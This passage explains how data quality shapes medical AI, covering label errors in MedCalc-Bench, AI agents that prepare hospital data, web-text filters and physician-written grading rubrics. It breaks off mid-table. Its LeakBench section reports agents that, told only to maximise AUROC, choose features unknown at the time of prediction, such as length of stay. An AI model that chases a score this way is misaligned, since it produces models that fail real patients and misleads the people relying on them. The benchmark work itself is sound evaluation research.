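The label problem affects newer models too. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) reports that two medical AI models, MedGemma 1.5 and LLaVA-Med, had their lowest scores on the darkest skin, 28.1% and 9.8%. But these figures come from a subset of an online collection, apparently the one in which Gröger and colleagues found many wrong diagnoses.

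Skin tone may not be the most important gap in the data. When Daneshjou and colleagues left out uncommon diseases, all three models improved, and ModelDerm no longer did worse on dark skin. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026), Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues tested a model trained on images of skin cancer and similar growths. Its balanced accuracy, which gives each category equal weight, was 0.62 on the kinds of conditions it was trained on and 0.21 on a collection made up mostly of other conditions, such as eczema and infections. Differences between skin tones ranged from 0.10 to 0.18 across four models, and the darkest skin did not always have the worst results. The comparison is rough because each skin-tone group had only 55 to 77 test images and the tests used different sets of categories. Still, a team that collected only more images of cancer on dark skin would leave many patients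 unserved, and a doctor who knows which diseases are common in a clinic could warn the team of this.

Filling such a gap may not take many labels. Kunwor and colleagues started from DermLIP, a model already trained on a wide range of skin images, and used ten labelled examples from each of seven disease categories. This gave a balanced accuracy of 0.41, compared with 0.36 when they used all the training examples. Guessing would give 0.14, so the 70 labelled images made a difference, but the accuracy is still far too low for diagnosis.

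## Correcting the answers in a medical calculation dataset

MedCalc-Bench is a dataset of 11,000 cases that developers use to test and train language models on the scores that doctors calculate from patients' notes. Correcting it record by record, as healthcare workers did with the synthetic diabetes patients, would take far too long. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) instead had AI agents recalculate the answers and asked physicians to work through only 50 cases.

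One such score, LACE, estimates the risk that a patient will die or unexpectedly return to hospital soon after discharge. The doctor finds four facts in the notes and converts them into points. In an example from Ye and colleagues, a 72-year-old man gets 4 points for a four-day stay, 3 for arriving as an emergency, 2 for his other illnesses and 2 for two recent emergency visits, for a total of 11. The score will be wrong if the doctor misreads the notes or misapplies the rule.

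### How the original answers were made

*MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) covers 55 popular calculators from MDCalc, a website widely used by doctors. Of these, 36 apply an equation and 19 add up points. GPT-3.5 matched patient notes, many of them from published case reports, with suitable calculators. GPT-4 then extracted the values each calculator needed, and the researchers' scripts computed the answer. This process found no usable notes for 21 calculators, so the researchers generated notes from templates or had clinicians write them.

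The dataset had 10,053 training cases and 1,047 test cases. A model's answer to an equation question counts as correct if it is within 5% of the label, while a points score has to match exactly. GPT-4 did best in the original test, with 50.9% of its answers correct.

Medical professionals had "verified and corrected" the values that GPT-4 extracted, so the faulty test labels described below got past human reviewers as well as software.

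### A haemoglobin value read as albumin

One test case describes a 58-year-old man with diabetes who arrived at an emergency department breathless and with dangerously acidic blood. The question asks for his albumin-corrected anion gap, which helps doctors find the cause of such acidity. The uncorrected gap comes from three blood values in the note:

anion gap = sodium − chloride − bicarbonate = 136 − 101 − 5 = 30

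This is far above the normal level of about 12. A shortage of albumin, a blood protein, can make the gap look smaller than it should, so doctors adjust for it:

corrected gap = anion gap + 2.5 × (4 − albumin in g/dL)

The note gives the man's haemoglobin, 17.1 g/dL, but not his albumin, and GPT-4 recorded the haemoglobin value as albumin. The script then calculated 30 + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −2.75, and this became the label.

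The correct answer is that the note lacks the information needed for the calculation. A model would have lost a point for giving this answer and gained one for repeating GPT-4's mistake. Normal albumin is about 4 g/dL, so a program could have caught the error without a physician by rejecting 17.1 as impossible.

Another case is harder to catch that way. The task was to correct a woman's sodium level for high blood sugar, but her blood sugar was dangerously low. Each number was plausible and the arithmetic was right, so a checker has to know what the calculation is for to find the error.

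Some faults were in the scripts. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, compared the code for all 55 calculators with published medical sources and found more than 20 errors. One script misspelled "liver disease", so every patient with that condition received zero points for it, a systematic label error.

### Two rounds of AI checks and one of physicians

Ye and colleagues began with an audit to see whether a larger effort was worthwhile. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, with access to web search five times on each test case. Each run included the note, the question, the original label and the values used to calculate it. The team flagged a label only if the model found a clinically meaningful error in at least four runs. They flagged 279 labels (26.6%) across 40 of the 55 calculators. A physician on the team picked seven flagged cases from his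 specialty and agreed with the criticism in all seven.

In the second round, five new runs were given only the note and the question, so the original label could not influence them. They looked up the scoring rule, did the arithmetic with code, and could answer "unknown" if the note lacked something essential. The team accepted an answer if at least four runs agreed, or if three agreed and another was very close. This produced new labels for 887 of the 1,047 test cases. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, and another 66 were "unknown". The remaining 160 cases did not have enough agreement for a new label.

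Three physicians then worked out the answers to 50 of the 286 disputed cases, with one physician for each case.

| Labels | Matched the physician | Average relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 of 50 (20%) | 72.7% |
| Recalculated by AI | 37 of 50 (74%) | 20.1% |

The relative error for a physician's answer y and a label ŷ is 2|y − ŷ| / (|y| + |ŷ|), so a label of 5 has a relative error of 22% if the physician's answer is 4. The averages exclude cases where the answer is "unknown".

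### How many labels were wrong

Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27.3% of the test labels are probably wrong or have no computable answer, far above the 3.3% average in the 2021 audit of general test sets. "At least" is too strong, because the figure counts all 286 disputed labels as errors, while the physicians agreed with the original label in 10 of the 50 cases they reviewed. If those cases were typical, about 229 labels, or 22%, would be wrong. The original labels may be right more often in the other disputed cases, since the reviewed ones were chosen for strong disagreement, but the 160 unsettled cases probably contain errors too. A reasonable estimate is that about a fifth of the labels were wrong.

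Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) had earlier reviewed the test set by hand in *From Scores to Steps* and found far fewer faults. They had a clinician recheck every questionable case, then removed 108 cases as faulty or outdated and kept 940. They may have found fewer faults because they did not recalculate every answer independently.

Some questions have more than one defensible answer. Krohn-Grimberghe describes a 51-year-old man weighing 49 kg whose blood creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, was 1.0 mg/dL at a clinic and 2.0 six days later in an emergency department. A standard formula estimates how well his kidneys work:

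creatinine clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine)

The emergency value gives 30 mL per minute and the clinic value gives 61. Both calculations are correct, so the dataset needs a rule for which visit to use. The physicians in Ye and colleagues' study found many questions that did not specify a time.

Official rules also change. To compare opioids, doctors convert each dose into the equivalent amount of morphine. For methadone doses above 60 mg a day, the conversion factor was 12 in older US guidance and is 4.7 in current guidance. A daily dose of 80 mg therefore counts as 960 mg of morphine under the older rule and 376 mg under the current one. Some states appear to have kept the older rule. An expert can choose one rule for the dataset, but using the other is not a medical mistake.

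Wrong labels also make models look less capable than they are. When Ye and colleagues tested four leading models in February 2026, the models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels and substantially higher against the corrected ones. Some of that increase may have come from similarities between these models and another language model that had produced most of the corrected labels.

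### Training on the old and new answers

Ye and colleagues then tested whether better labels produce a better model. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, in which the model answers questions and a program rewards answers that match the labels. One copy trained on the original labels and the other on the new ones. Both used the same 4,593 training cases, in the same order and with the same settings.

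Each copy answered every question eight times. An answer earned 0.1 for being in a readable format and another 0.9 for matching the label. The program then compared each reward R with the average of the eight:

advantage = R − average R

Suppose all eight answers are readable and two match the label. The average reward is (2 × 1 + 6 × 0.1) / 8 = 0.325. The matching answers have an advantage of 0.675 and the others have −0.225, so training makes answers like the two matching ones more likely. If none of the eight match, each gets a reward of 0.1, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the case.

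A wrong label is therefore most harmful when the model sometimes makes the same mistake. If one of its eight attempts reads haemoglobin as albumin, a label like −2.75 reinforces that attempt. The model simply learns nothing from the case if none of its attempts reproduces the error. This may help explain why even the copy trained on the original labels improved, from 28% to 38.4% on the physicians' 50 cases.

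| Tested on | Trained on original labels | Trained on new labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cases answered by physicians | 38.4% | 51.9% | 13.5 points |
| 887 cases with new labels | 62.6% | 71.4% | 8.7 points before rounding |
| Three related test sets | 61.6–78.2% | 63.0–79.2% | 0.9 points after adjustment |

The physicians' cases provide the most trustworthy comparison because their answers did not come from the agents that made the new training labels. But 13.5 points on 50 cases is only about seven cases, and the two sets of labels differed most on these cases.

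The 887-case comparison is larger but less independent, since the same AI procedure produced both the test labels and the new training labels. A model could score higher by learning that procedure's conventions. In particular, none of the original labels was "unknown", so the copy trained on them was never rewarded for declining to answer. "Unknown" was the right answer in 7.4% of the 887 cases, so up to 7.4 of the 8.7 points could come from learning when to decline, which is useful in medicine but is a different skill from calculating correctly.

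The three related test sets were two later revisions of MedCalc-Bench, and MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. The new labels helped only slightly on these sets, but did not make the model worse on any of them. Ye and colleagues also repeated the training with nine combinations of settings, and the copy trained on the new labels always did better on the 887 cases. Since only the labels differed, the experiment is good evidence that correcting them improved the model, though the size of the improvement is uncertain.

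### Where the medical knowledge came from

The agents made the 4,593 new training labels by applying scoring rules that medical researchers had developed and published. No physician wrote or corrected any of the labels. The improvement still depended on medical expertise, but most of that expertise was available in writing.

Krohn-Grimberghe measured how much these written rules help a model at test time. GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, answered 51.9% of 1,100 questions correctly without them and 81.5% when the prompt included the relevant rule. Adding instructions on how to work through the problem raised this only to 82.0%. Krohn-Grimberghe did the project alone over four weekends, using AI models to help check the code and search the medical literature.

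In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) use GPT-5.5 to turn each published rule into a short program and repair it if it fails on eight training cases. A specially trained copy of Qwen3-8B then finds the values in the patient's note, and the program calculates the answer. This system got 86.7% of the answers right on a corrected version of MedCalc-Bench, compared with 69.5% for a Qwen3-8B trained to answer directly. Zhong and colleagues chose the corrected version because of the audits.

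Most of the remaining difficulty seems to come from reading the notes. The system extracted 97.5% of the values correctly, but a calculator needs six values on average. If errors are independent, the chance of getting all six right is 0.975⁶, or 86%, which is close to the system's actual accuracy.

The physicians' 50 answers in Ye and colleagues' study also showed that the new labels were generally better than the old ones. Without those answers, the team would have known only that one AI system disagreed with another. The answers could also reveal that the agents had consistently misunderstood a scoring rule. A single expert judgment could then lead to many corrections, because the team also fixed other cases that used the same calculator, including ones that no physician had seen.

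This approach suits medical calculation unusually well because each score has a published definition. The eye specialists who adjudicated retinal photographs also had a grading protocol, but they could not use a formula to determine whether a red dot was a damaged vessel or dust.

### Sending only disputed cases to experts

Having the physicians review only disputed cases made good use of their time. They disagreed with the original label in 40 of the 50 cases. If about a fifth of all test labels are wrong, 50 randomly chosen cases would have contained only about ten errors.

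The drawback is that Ye and colleagues did not have physicians answer the cases on which the AI systems agreed. If GPT-4 and Gemini misread a note in the same way, the new label would match the old one and the error would go unnoticed. Yamagishi and colleagues guarded against this in their chest CT study by having radiologists label some randomly chosen reports too.

Running the same model five times gives limited protection. If each run independently made an error in one case out of five, at least four of the five would be wrong in only 0.7% of cases:

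5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.0067

But if the model gets a scoring rule wrong, all five runs are likely to make the same mistake, and the vote will make the incorrect answer look certain. The new labels differed from the physicians' answers in 13 of the 50 cases, even though the runs had largely agreed on those labels. Some of these differences may come from errors shared across runs, and others from ambiguous questions or physician mistakes, which a second physician could have helped to identify.

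He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used models from six different companies instead. Their task was to sort what maths tutors said to students into 30 categories, such as particular teaching strategies. Two education experts had written a codebook, a set of instructions that defines the categories. The six models applied its first draft to 6,595 remarks, and the researchers measured how much they disagreed on each:

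disagreement = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c) / log₂ 6

Here p(c) is the share of models that chose category c. The result is 0 if all six agree and 1 if each chooses a different category. An even split between two categories gives 0.39.

The researchers then tried several ways of using these disagreements to improve the codebook. They had the six models apply each version to 4,032 other remarks, and compared the models' combined answers with labels the two experts had agreed on.

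| Codebook | Time from each expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Starting point | 53.4% |
| Revised by AI alone | None | 53.1% |
| AI's revisions, edited by experts | 0.9 hours | 52.0–53.7% |
| Revised by AI from experts' answers to its questions | 3.0 hours | Up to 60.5% |
| Revised by AI from experts' labels and reasons for 120 disputed remarks | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Revised by the experts themselves | Weekly work over six months | 57.8% |

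AI alone could find the difficult remarks but could not improve the codebook, presumably because no published source defined these categories the way MDCalc defines a risk score. Having experts edit the AI's proposals hardly helped either. The codebook improved most when the experts judged disputed remarks without seeing the models' answers and explained their reasons, and an AI model then turned those explanations into general instructions.

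The 2.8 hours understate the expertise involved, because the two experts had already spent months developing the categories and labelling tutors' remarks. They also did this task last, after practising on the other two. Their earlier labels served as the reference standard, but the experts had not updated those labels as their codebook changed, which may have lowered the final codebook's score. Even with the best codebook, the models disagreed with the experts on about one remark in three.

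## AI agents that prepare hospital data

The agents that recalculated MedCalc-Bench's answers started from a finished dataset. A hospital that wants its own prediction model usually has to first build a dataset from tables its staff filled in for other purposes. Researchers are now giving this job to AI agents too.

### From hospital tables to a prediction model

A hospital database keeps admissions, diagnoses, lab results and prescriptions in separate tables, and one long stay can produce thousands of lab results. Most prediction models need a single table with one labeled row per patient or admission. An agent builds this table by writing a short program, running it, reading the output or error message, and then writing the next program. It typically links the tables by patient number, chooses which patients to include, summarizes each patient's measurements as a few features, converts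 units, handles missing values, sets test patients aside and trains a model.

Many wrong choices in data preparation produce no error message. Suppose a hospital wants to predict at admission which patients will die during their stay, and the agent includes length of stay as a feature. The program runs and the test score goes up, but at admission nobody knows how long a patient will stay.

### How CliMB-DC divides the work

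*CliMB* (Saveliev, 2024) presents an assistant that lets doctors who do research build a prediction model by describing what they want in ordinary language. In evaluations that included such doctors, it was better than plain GPT-4 at planning, avoiding errors and running code, and it produced better-performing models. Its successor, CliMB-DC, focuses more on the data. Saveliev and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards Human-Guided, Data-Centric LLM Co-Pilots* that mishandling data in fields such as healthcare can lead to harmful decisions.

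CliMB-DC splits the job between two language-model agents. The coordinator plans the work and revises the plan as results come in. The worker carries out each step by writing code or running ready-made tools that check the data for problems such as missing values and doubtful labels. A human expert answers questions and approves decisions. In one published log, the agent flags columns for possible leakage and the user confirms them.

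In the comparison with rival agents, all the systems ran on the same language model, the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, so differences between them should come from how they were built and what help they received. Saveliev and colleagues do not report who played the expert. If it was a developer who already knew what was wrong with each dataset, the experiment shows that the system can use correct answers, but not that a busy doctor would give them.

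### Repeated visits and a change of country

Researchers usually score survival models by the C-index, or concordance index. It is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the model gave the higher risk to the one who died first:

C-index = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × pairs with equal predicted risk) / comparable pairs

A pair is comparable only if the records show who died first. Here is an invented example.

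| Patient | Last known status | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| A | Died after 1 year | 0.6 |
| B | Left the study alive after 2 years | 0.7 |
| C | Died after 3 years | 0.5 |
| D | Alive after 5 years | 0.2 |

B cannot be compared with C or D, because B may have died before or after either of them. The model correctly orders three of the four remaining pairs, all except A and B, so its C-index is 0.75. The C-index has the same scale as the AUROC and also depends only on the ranking.

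The first of the three case studies used a liver-disease dataset with repeated measurements, so that one patient could have many rows. An agent that mistakes the rows for different patients and splits them at random will put the same people in both the training and the test set. If each patient has k rows and a share f of all rows goes into training, then for any row in the test set

chance that the same patient is also in the training set = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ⁻¹

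If each patient has six visits and 80% of rows are randomly assigned to training, the chance that the patient in a given test row also appears in the training data is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%. The model can then score well by recognising patients. A program can detect the problem by checking for repeated patient numbers, which requires no knowledge of liver disease.

Repairing it is harder. In another log, the user tells the agent to keep each patient's last follow-up visit. This is reasonable if doctors will use the model on patients already in their care and survival is counted from that visit. For newly diagnosed patients, it would be leakage, because the model would be trained on results that doctors don't have at diagnosis. For example, someone who died a year after diagnosis may have had their last blood test when their liver was already failing.

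In the prostate-cancer case, the systems had to transfer a model from American records to British ones. Software can show that age or tumour stage differs between the two sets of records. Whether the patients themselves differ, or British and American hospitals record the same tumour differently, is harder to determine from the data alone. A difference between the patients would be covariate shift, while a difference in recording calls for recoding a column.

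### A near-perfect score

The lung-cancer dataset contained variables that leaked the outcome. One run that reintroduced these variables scored 0.995, far higher than the valid runs, so anyone choosing a model by score would have picked a useless one.

A model can do well in testing and still be useless in a clinic. Suppose a dataset has a column for cause of death, which is blank for everyone who survived. A model trained on this dataset learns that a blank means survival. It scores almost perfectly on the test patients because their records also cover the outcome. But the column is blank for every patient who walks into a clinic, so the model would predict that they will all survive.

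The rival agents produced valid results in 80% of runs once they were told which variables leaked. This suggests that much of CliMB-DC's advantage came from knowing which variables leaked rather than from its design. In one comparison, a rival called LAMBDA produced valid results in 40% of its runs without any help.

However, in the published log, CliMB-DC's agent proposed the list of leaking columns itself, and the user only confirmed it. The rivals also ran on GPT-4o, so they presumably had the same medical knowledge available. CliMB-DC's design may have helped by raising the issue of leakage before training began. A reminder to check for leakage might have helped the rivals as much as a list of columns did, but that would need a separate test. Even with the list, one run in five still failed. An agent told which columns to drop can still bring them back, for example by reloading the original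 file halfway through.

### Do newer agents notice leakage?

In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested models newer than GPT-4o on much the same problem. They generated artificial hospital admissions in which complications that arose in hospital, procedures and length of stay became available only later. Agents had to choose the features for a model that predicts death in hospital. In one condition, the instructions were to get the highest AUROC, with no mention of when the prediction would be made. In the other, the instructions also required the model to predict at admission and use nothing recorded later.

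| Model | Tested in 2026 | Runs with leakage, time not stated | Runs with leakage, told to predict at admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | August | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | August | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | September | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Claude Fable 5.1 avoided leakage in both conditions, but this result comes from a chat session, not a series of ten runs. Even ten runs without leakage are compatible with a true leakage rate of up to 31%. The raw logs of the August runs are missing.

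GPT-6 Astra left out length of stay once it was told when the prediction model would be used, so it evidently could recognize that this variable is unknown at admission. The earlier instructions had not included the time of use, and the agent did not make the obvious assumption. An experienced analyst would probably have asked. Still, agents now need less help. The competing agents in the lung-cancer case received a list of leaking variables, whereas the September models needed one sentence about the prediction model's purpose, which whoever ordered it could have written.

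A simple program that keeps adding whichever feature most improves the score also selected every leaking variable in all ten of its runs, so the tendency towards leakage is not specific to language models.

Bao and colleagues found that leakage can be much harder to see than in the lung-cancer run, where the score was suspiciously high. In one repaired model, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.78 when the leaking variables were removed, and 0.86 would not have looked odd. On 430,731 real admissions from a Boston hospital, leakage added only 0.07 to the AUROC but 0.38 to the AUPRC, which depends on how many of the patients a model flags go on to have the event. Only someone who already has a clean model to compare with could notice the increase in AUPRC.

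Column names also matter. Bao and colleagues gave the leaking columns misleading names, such as "severity_index" for length of stay. A small open model, Qwen2.5-14B, then selected a leaking column in all three of its usable runs, compared with three of five under the original names. The samples are tiny, but a plausible explanation is that a model can apply knowledge about hospital stays only if it can identify which columns describe them.

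A more dependable safeguard is to record when each column becomes available and have a program reject any feature built from a column that becomes available after the time of prediction. In the tests, this caught every leak, whatever the columns were called, without using a language model. But someone has to supply the times. For the real data, Bao and colleagues worked them out from what each field means, and no independent clinicians have checked them.

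### Wrong units and impossible values

In *HealthAgentBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can find faults in the entries themselves, unlike leakage, which is a fault in how a column is used. They took eight tables of real hospital records, with more than 800,000 rows combined, and used fixed rules to plant errors in them. Some values were physically impossible, had a misplaced decimal point or were in the wrong unit. Other records contradicted each other or the patient's recorded age or sex. To pass, an agent had to find every planted error, and at least a tenth of the rows it flagged had to contain errors.

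| Agent | Audits passed, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 |

The pass mark is strict, so these figures understate how well the agents perform. In the audit that combined all the error types, Opus 5.5 found all 69 planted errors, and 79% of the rows it flagged contained genuine errors. Sonnet 5.5 found 58. Ten of the 11 it missed were prescriptions with a misplaced decimal point, because it had not checked prescriptions systematically. Either result would be useful to a hospital as a first pass, but a hospital would particularly want an audit to catch tenfold dosing errors.

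Both agents had some help in that audit, because the instructions listed the kinds of error to look for. Four of the eight audits included such a list, and the other four asked only for a general check of the same data. All the planted errors followed rules, so a good enough set of rules could find them. The test has no cases like the patients near the county border, whose records look normal.

The agents did better at building models. Liu and colleagues set 11 such tasks, six on predicting new diagnoses and five on cancer survival, and compared the results with models that people had designed. GPT-6 Astra passed all 11, and every other agent passed at least seven. GPT-6 Astra's breast cancer model had a C-index of 0.809, against 0.779 for the better of two standard methods. All 30 survival models beat both standard methods on the C-index, but five failed because their predicted survival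 times were not accurate enough, which the C-index doesn't measure.

Before the agents started the diagnosis tasks, Liu and colleagues deleted everything in the test patients' records that happened after the moment of prediction. Agents had made mistakes with this step elsewhere. One problem remained in the training records, where some hospital visits began before that moment but had end dates after it. Reviewers found heart attack prediction code that was vulnerable to this problem. Sonnet 5.5 corrected for it in its pancreatic cancer model.

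### Definitions that are not in the database

Even clean entries rarely contain the quantity a researcher wants. For example, most databases have no column in their original tables for the SOFA score, which measures how badly a patient's organs are failing. To calculate the score, an agent needs the database's codes for drugs that raise blood pressure, a way to match oxygen readings with ventilator settings, and a rule for handling missing measurements, as well as the published definition.

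*M4Bench* (Ill, Al Attrach and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 28 tasks of this kind, with or without written instructions that two clinicians had reviewed. Each attempt's score was the average share of values that matched a hidden reference table. The instructions raised the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.5, by 0.136 and improved their results on 26 of the 28 tasks. Two Claude models gained 0.120.

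Instructions for the wrong task helped no more than no instructions, so the benefit of the correct instructions came from their content. On eight tasks, the clinical rules without any database codes raised the score by 0.162. The full instructions added another 0.024, which could easily be chance. In these tasks, then, the agents mostly lacked a complete statement of the rules and could navigate the tables without help.

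Even with instructions, the agents passed every check in only 25 of 280 attempts, compared with 13 of 280 without. A score that is right for most patients can be good enough for some research, but nobody should trust a table the agents produce without checking it.

The reference answers also have faults. Ill and colleagues took them from public code that many researchers use, and their clinicians found places where it departs from good medicine. For example, it counts a missing organ measurement as zero, which indicates a healthy organ. Some of the code also uses information from after the event, such as a calculation of a patient's normal kidney function that relies on diagnoses recorded at discharge. An agent that reproduced this calculation perfectly would pass the benchmark but would introduce leakage into any model meant for use at admission.

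### Could agents take over the expert's part?

There is a good case that AI agents will take over most of the work of preparing hospital data. In the lung-cancer study, the rival agents needed a list of leaking variables, but a year and a half later a single sentence was enough. Each audit took Opus 5.5 about ten minutes and cost $3.87, so a hospital could run one every night. Where an agent lacks a rule, an expert has to write it down only once, and every later project can use it. Much local knowledge is probably already in manuals or training handouts, which an agent can read faster than a new employee. An agent can also ask the expert for what it lacks, as CliMB-DC does, and the expert would then answer a few questions instead of preparing the data.

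One argument against using AI agents to prepare hospital data is that some facts are never written down because everyone on the ward knows them. The pneumonia records, for example, did not mention that asthma patients went straight to intensive care. An agent cannot look up such a fact, and it will ask about it only if something in the data seems strange.

Bao and colleagues came across a possible example. They had real records from 14 Chinese hospitals, and left out two whose recorded death rates were implausibly low. Any agent could apply that rule. It could not tell from the table why the rates were low. Perhaps staff often left the outcome field blank. Or perhaps families there take dying patients home, in which case many patients recorded as discharged alive died within days, and the labels are systematically wrong for the sickest of them. The two explanations call for different repairs,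 and a records clerk at either hospital might settle the matter in one phone call. (In this study it made little difference, as the conclusions were the same with all 14 hospitals included.)

The 2026 results fit both cases. Agents now do well when the necessary knowledge is general or included in the prompt, but they still fail when a fact about the particular project is missing. Better models will probably get better at guessing that fact or asking for it. Existing benchmarks can't show how far this improvement will go, because their designers must write down the fact an answer depends on before they can score the answer. A better test would give an agent a hospital's raw tables and a way to contact its staff, then record which questions it asked.

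## Choosing web text for language models

General-purpose language models learn mainly from web pages rather than hospital records. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in trillions of tokens of text. Much of the web consists of adverts, spam and broken pages, and no team could read it all, so developers use software to choose which pages to use. In one large experiment, people's ratings of web pages poorly predicted which ones improved a model.

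### How a text filter works

Developers first use simple rules to remove duplicates, pages in the wrong language and pages made up mostly of symbols. Many then apply a trained classifier, a method that *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) describes step by step. The developer collects a random sample of the web crawl and a small set of text that seems good, such as encyclopedia articles. A program turns each document into a list of numbers and learns to tell the two groups apart. It then scores every document in the crawl, and the developer keeps, say, the top 10%.

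If the two groups are the same size, an ideal classifier gives document x the score

score(x) = g(x) / (g(x) + w(x))

Here g(x) is how common such documents are in the good set, and w(x) is how common they are in the crawl. Suppose step-by-step explanations make up 3% of the good set and 0.1% of the crawl, while news reports make up 10% of the good set and 20% of the crawl. Explanations then score 0.97 and news reports 0.33. The filter keeps the explanations and drops the news, even though the good set contains more news than explanations.

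Nait Saada and colleagues trained small models on text filtered with varying strictness. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on school science questions, but with some good sets it also made the models worse at predicting text from the good set. They conclude that the classifier helps mainly by removing bad text, not by finding text that resembles the good examples. When the good set consisted of mathematical web pages, however, the strictest filter lowered accuracy, probably because the remaining text was too specialised.

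### DataComp-LM and the human raters

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) sets up a contest between datasets. Entrants choose the training text for a language model, and the rules fix the model's design and training recipe. Since only the text differs, this is data-centric work in the strict sense. The main pool contains 240 trillion tokens of web text, and the trained models are scored on up to 53 tests. The team ran 416 experiments of its own.

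Its best filter used fastText, a small program that classifies documents by the words and short phrases in them. The team trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them good examples and half random pages from the crawl. The filter raised the main score of a model with about a billion parameters from 27.5% to 30.2%. This score averages 22 of the tests, scaled so that guessing earns 0% and perfect answers earn 100%. Six other methods did less well, including some that needed far more computation.

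The team also chose the filter's good examples by comparing the scores they led to. With a larger model, Wikipedia articles, which many people would have picked, led to a score of 35.7%. The score was 41.0% when the good examples were popular explanations from a Reddit forum and a collection of instructions with mostly model-written answers.

Li and colleagues then checked whether human ratings could have predicted the best filter. Sixteen people rated 499 documents and agreed with each other 71% of the time. AskLLM, a filter that asks a language model whether a document would be useful for training, matched their ratings best, with an AUROC of about 0.82. But the model trained on AskLLM's selection scored only about 28.5%, while several versions of the fastText filter led to scores above 31%.

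One possible reason is that a rater sees a single page, but the page's value for training depends on what else the crawl contains. A well-written news report adds little if the training data already includes many similar ones.

The raters were unpaid AI graduate students and professors judging general web pages. They knew about machine learning but had no particular knowledge of the pages' subjects, so the result doesn't show whether a cardiologist could pick out bad pages about heart failure. The experiment compared filters with the ratings but didn't include training a model on text that people had chosen, and 499 documents would have been far too few for that.

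### Why a hospital cannot copy the method

Li and colleagues could try many filters and measure the results, so they did not need to know in advance what good text looks like. A hospital usually has too few test patients for this, so a chance result can look like an improvement, as in the Pima experiments.

Suppose a team compares 100 equally good versions, each with a true accuracy of 80%, on 200 patients. Chance alone typically moves each measured accuracy by

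√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 2.8 points

If these errors are independent, the highest of the 100 scores will be about 7 points too high. With 20,000 test questions, it would be only 0.7 points too high. (Versions tested on the same patients tend to be lucky or unlucky together, so the real inflation would be smaller in both cases.)

Web text is also so plentiful that filtering mistakes do little harm. A developer can discard nine pages out of ten and still have trillions of tokens, and the facts on a wrongly removed page usually appear on other pages. A hospital with 900 sepsis patients can't discard 810 of them, and it may have only one patient with a particular rare condition.

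Much of the human knowledge in the experiment came from the contest's broad tests, whose answers people had already settled. A hospital has to build its own test. If it scores its data by predicted spending or by a doctor's first antibiotic order, trying more versions of the data will only fit the model more closely to the wrong target.

### Medical text chosen by a model

The same kind of filter can select specialist text. *Biomed-Enriched* (Touchent, Godey and de la Clergerie, 2025) started with 133 million paragraphs from published medical articles, partly because privacy rules make most hospital notes unavailable. The language model Llama 3.1 70B rated 400,000 paragraphs for educational value and marked those about patient care. A much smaller model learned to reproduce these ratings and labels, then applied the same scheme to the remaining paragraphs.

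The team then continued training the same seven-billion-parameter model on different versions of the collection, using the same settings and 33.6 billion tokens each time. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Training text | Average of nine medical tests | Professional Medicine | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All articles | 60.4 | 59.9 | 44.9 | 41.9 |
| Low-rated paragraphs removed | 60.3 | 58.8 | 45.6 | 43.1 |
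| Clinical articles repeated ten times | 58.7 | 64.0 | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| Several changes combined | 61.1 | 61.4 | 47.2 | 42.8 |

The best version improved the average by only 0.7 points, although it matched the results of the unfiltered text with about a third of the training. Repeating clinical articles raised the Professional Medicine score by 4 points, or 11 of that test's 272 questions, but lowered the scores on the two larger exams. Whether to repeat them therefore depends on which exam most resembles the model's future work, and judging that requires knowledge of the work. No version used paragraphs chosen by doctors, so the experiment can't show whether doctors would have chosen better than Llama.

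### Grading criteria written by physicians

After pretraining, developers train models to give useful answers. Many medical questions have no single correct answer that a program can check, so experts write a list of criteria for each question. A language model then grades each answer against the list. The best-known medical collection is OpenAI's HealthBench, which has 48,562 criteria written by physicians for 5,000 health conversations.

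Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give an example of such a list. A 65 kg man has dangerously acidic blood, and a standard formula gives the bicarbonate he needs:

40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq

Giving the full 780 mEq at once could harm him, so the reference answer recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours. One criterion rewards the formula, another the smaller dose, and a third the explanation for the difference. GPT-4o wrote these criteria with access to the reference answer, and without it might have rewarded the full dose.

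Gunjal's team, at the data company Scale AI, ran a controlled comparison, which most other work on the subject lacks. They trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in six ways on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations, then tested each version on 1,000 others using the physicians' criteria. In all but the first method, the judge marked the model's answers and training favoured those with above-average marks, as in the MedCalc-Bench experiment.

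| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
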